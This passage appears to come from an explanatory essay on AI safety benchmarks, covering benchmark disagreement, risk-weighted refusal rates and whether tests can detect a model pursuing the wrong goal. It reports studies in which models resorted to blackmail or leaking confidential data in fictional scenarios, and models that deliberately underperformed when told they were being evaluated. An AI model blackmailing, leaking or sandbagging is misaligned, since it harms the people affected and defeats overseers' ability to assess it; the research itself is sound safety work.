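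We should also expect disagreement between tests of such different tasks. A model can recognise a dangerous action in someone else's record and still follow a malicious instruction in an email. Wang and colleagues conclude only that developers cannot substitute one benchmark for another when choosing between models. Their evidence supports this conclusion however many underlying factors there are.

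Together, these studies are good evidence against relying on a single safety score, but much weaker evidence for any particular list of safety properties. The number of factors changes with the models, benchmarks and scoring methods that researchers include.

### How benchmarks could measure safety better

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and made ten recommendations. They want benchmark developers to define each harm separately, explain whose values decide what counts as harm and list the risks the benchmark leaves out. They also recommend open-ended searches for new failures, because 81% of the benchmarks covered only known risks with predetermined tests.

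Another recommendation is to replace pass rates with estimates of risk, as safety engineers do. As a first step, Yu and colleagues multiply a model's failure rate on one kind of request by how often people make such requests. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of a benchmark's requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those about hate and toxicity. In a large collection of real conversations, these categories made up about 0.05% and 0.14% of requests. Out of a million requests, the model would then fail to refuse about 11 of the 500 about self-harm and 69 of the 1,400 about hate and toxicity.

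The expected number of failures differs by a factor of six, even though the refusal rates look almost equal. The number of failures doesn't measure harm, because one bad answer about self-harm may do more damage than many insults. Yu and colleagues therefore also want benchmarks to grade severity on a justified scale, and found that only 14 of the 210 did so. The calculation also assumes that real requests are as hard to refuse as those in the benchmark.

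### Do any of these benchmarks detect a wrong goal?

A test can reveal that a model is competently pursuing an unintended objective only if the model can do the intended task and pursuing the intended goal would lead to different behavior than pursuing other goals. CoinRun met this second condition once researchers moved the coin.

Most benchmarks in these studies do not meet both conditions. Refusal benchmarks cover only one part of what developers intend. Desai and colleagues excluded benchmarks that needed more than one exchange with the model, so their collection cannot show what an agent pursues over a long task. In the review by Yu and colleagues, 68% of benchmarks used single exchanges. Only five of the 210 fell into a category for well-documented problems that safety tests tend to neglect, such as distribution shift. A wrong goal is most likely to show under distribution shift.

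MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test come closer to measuring whether a model pursues the wrong objective, because a model can do well by some other standard while behaving in ways people do not want. But an agent that harms other characters in one of MACHIAVELLI's text adventures may only be following the game's objective.

The study by Wang and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison. Besides using the four benchmarks, they placed models in fictional scenarios where the models could resort to blackmail or leak confidential information. Mistral-Large did so in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. The researchers compared these results with resistance to hidden instructions, a form of adversarial robustness. After adjusting for general knowledge, they found a correlation of 0.28 between robustness and avoiding blackmail or leaks across 21 models.

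That correlation is too uncertain to support either side. If the two measures were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 21% of the time (p = 0.21). When the researchers allowed for similarities among models from the same company, the plausible range ran from −0.30 to 0.57. Detecting a correlation of 0.28 four times out of five would take about 100 independent models, by a standard approximation. Results from the blackmail and leaking scenarios also agreed only moderately with each other, and role-play may explain the models' behavior in them.

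Another comparison hints that how well a model resists bad users differs from how well it avoids bad conduct of its own. With the same adjustment, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks but only 0.13 with avoiding blackmail or leaks. The first correlation is unsurprising, because AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure compliance with harmful requests. However, the plausible range for the gap between the two correlations includes zero once the calculation allows for similarities among models from the same company.

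The correlation studies therefore neither confirm nor undermine the distinction between robustness and alignment. To test how far the two vary together, researchers would need to measure each with at least two methods on the same large set of models. For example, they could use both a rule-based score and a human judge to measure resistance to hidden instructions, and use the same two methods to measure cheating on tasks that the models can solve honestly. If the two measures of cheating agreed with each other better than each did with the robustness measure scored the same way, the difference would be hard to attribute to the scoring method.

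Such a study would also have to account for models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told some models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, then looked for answers that did not fit the models' estimated or past abilities. Two checks together caught 94–97% of the altered runs. These models were only following a prompt, however, and the researchers do not claim the checks would catch a model trained to evade them.

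Even if robustness and alignment were strongly correlated, some robust models could still be misaligned. A developer deciding whether to release a model therefore needs to test that model's goals directly.
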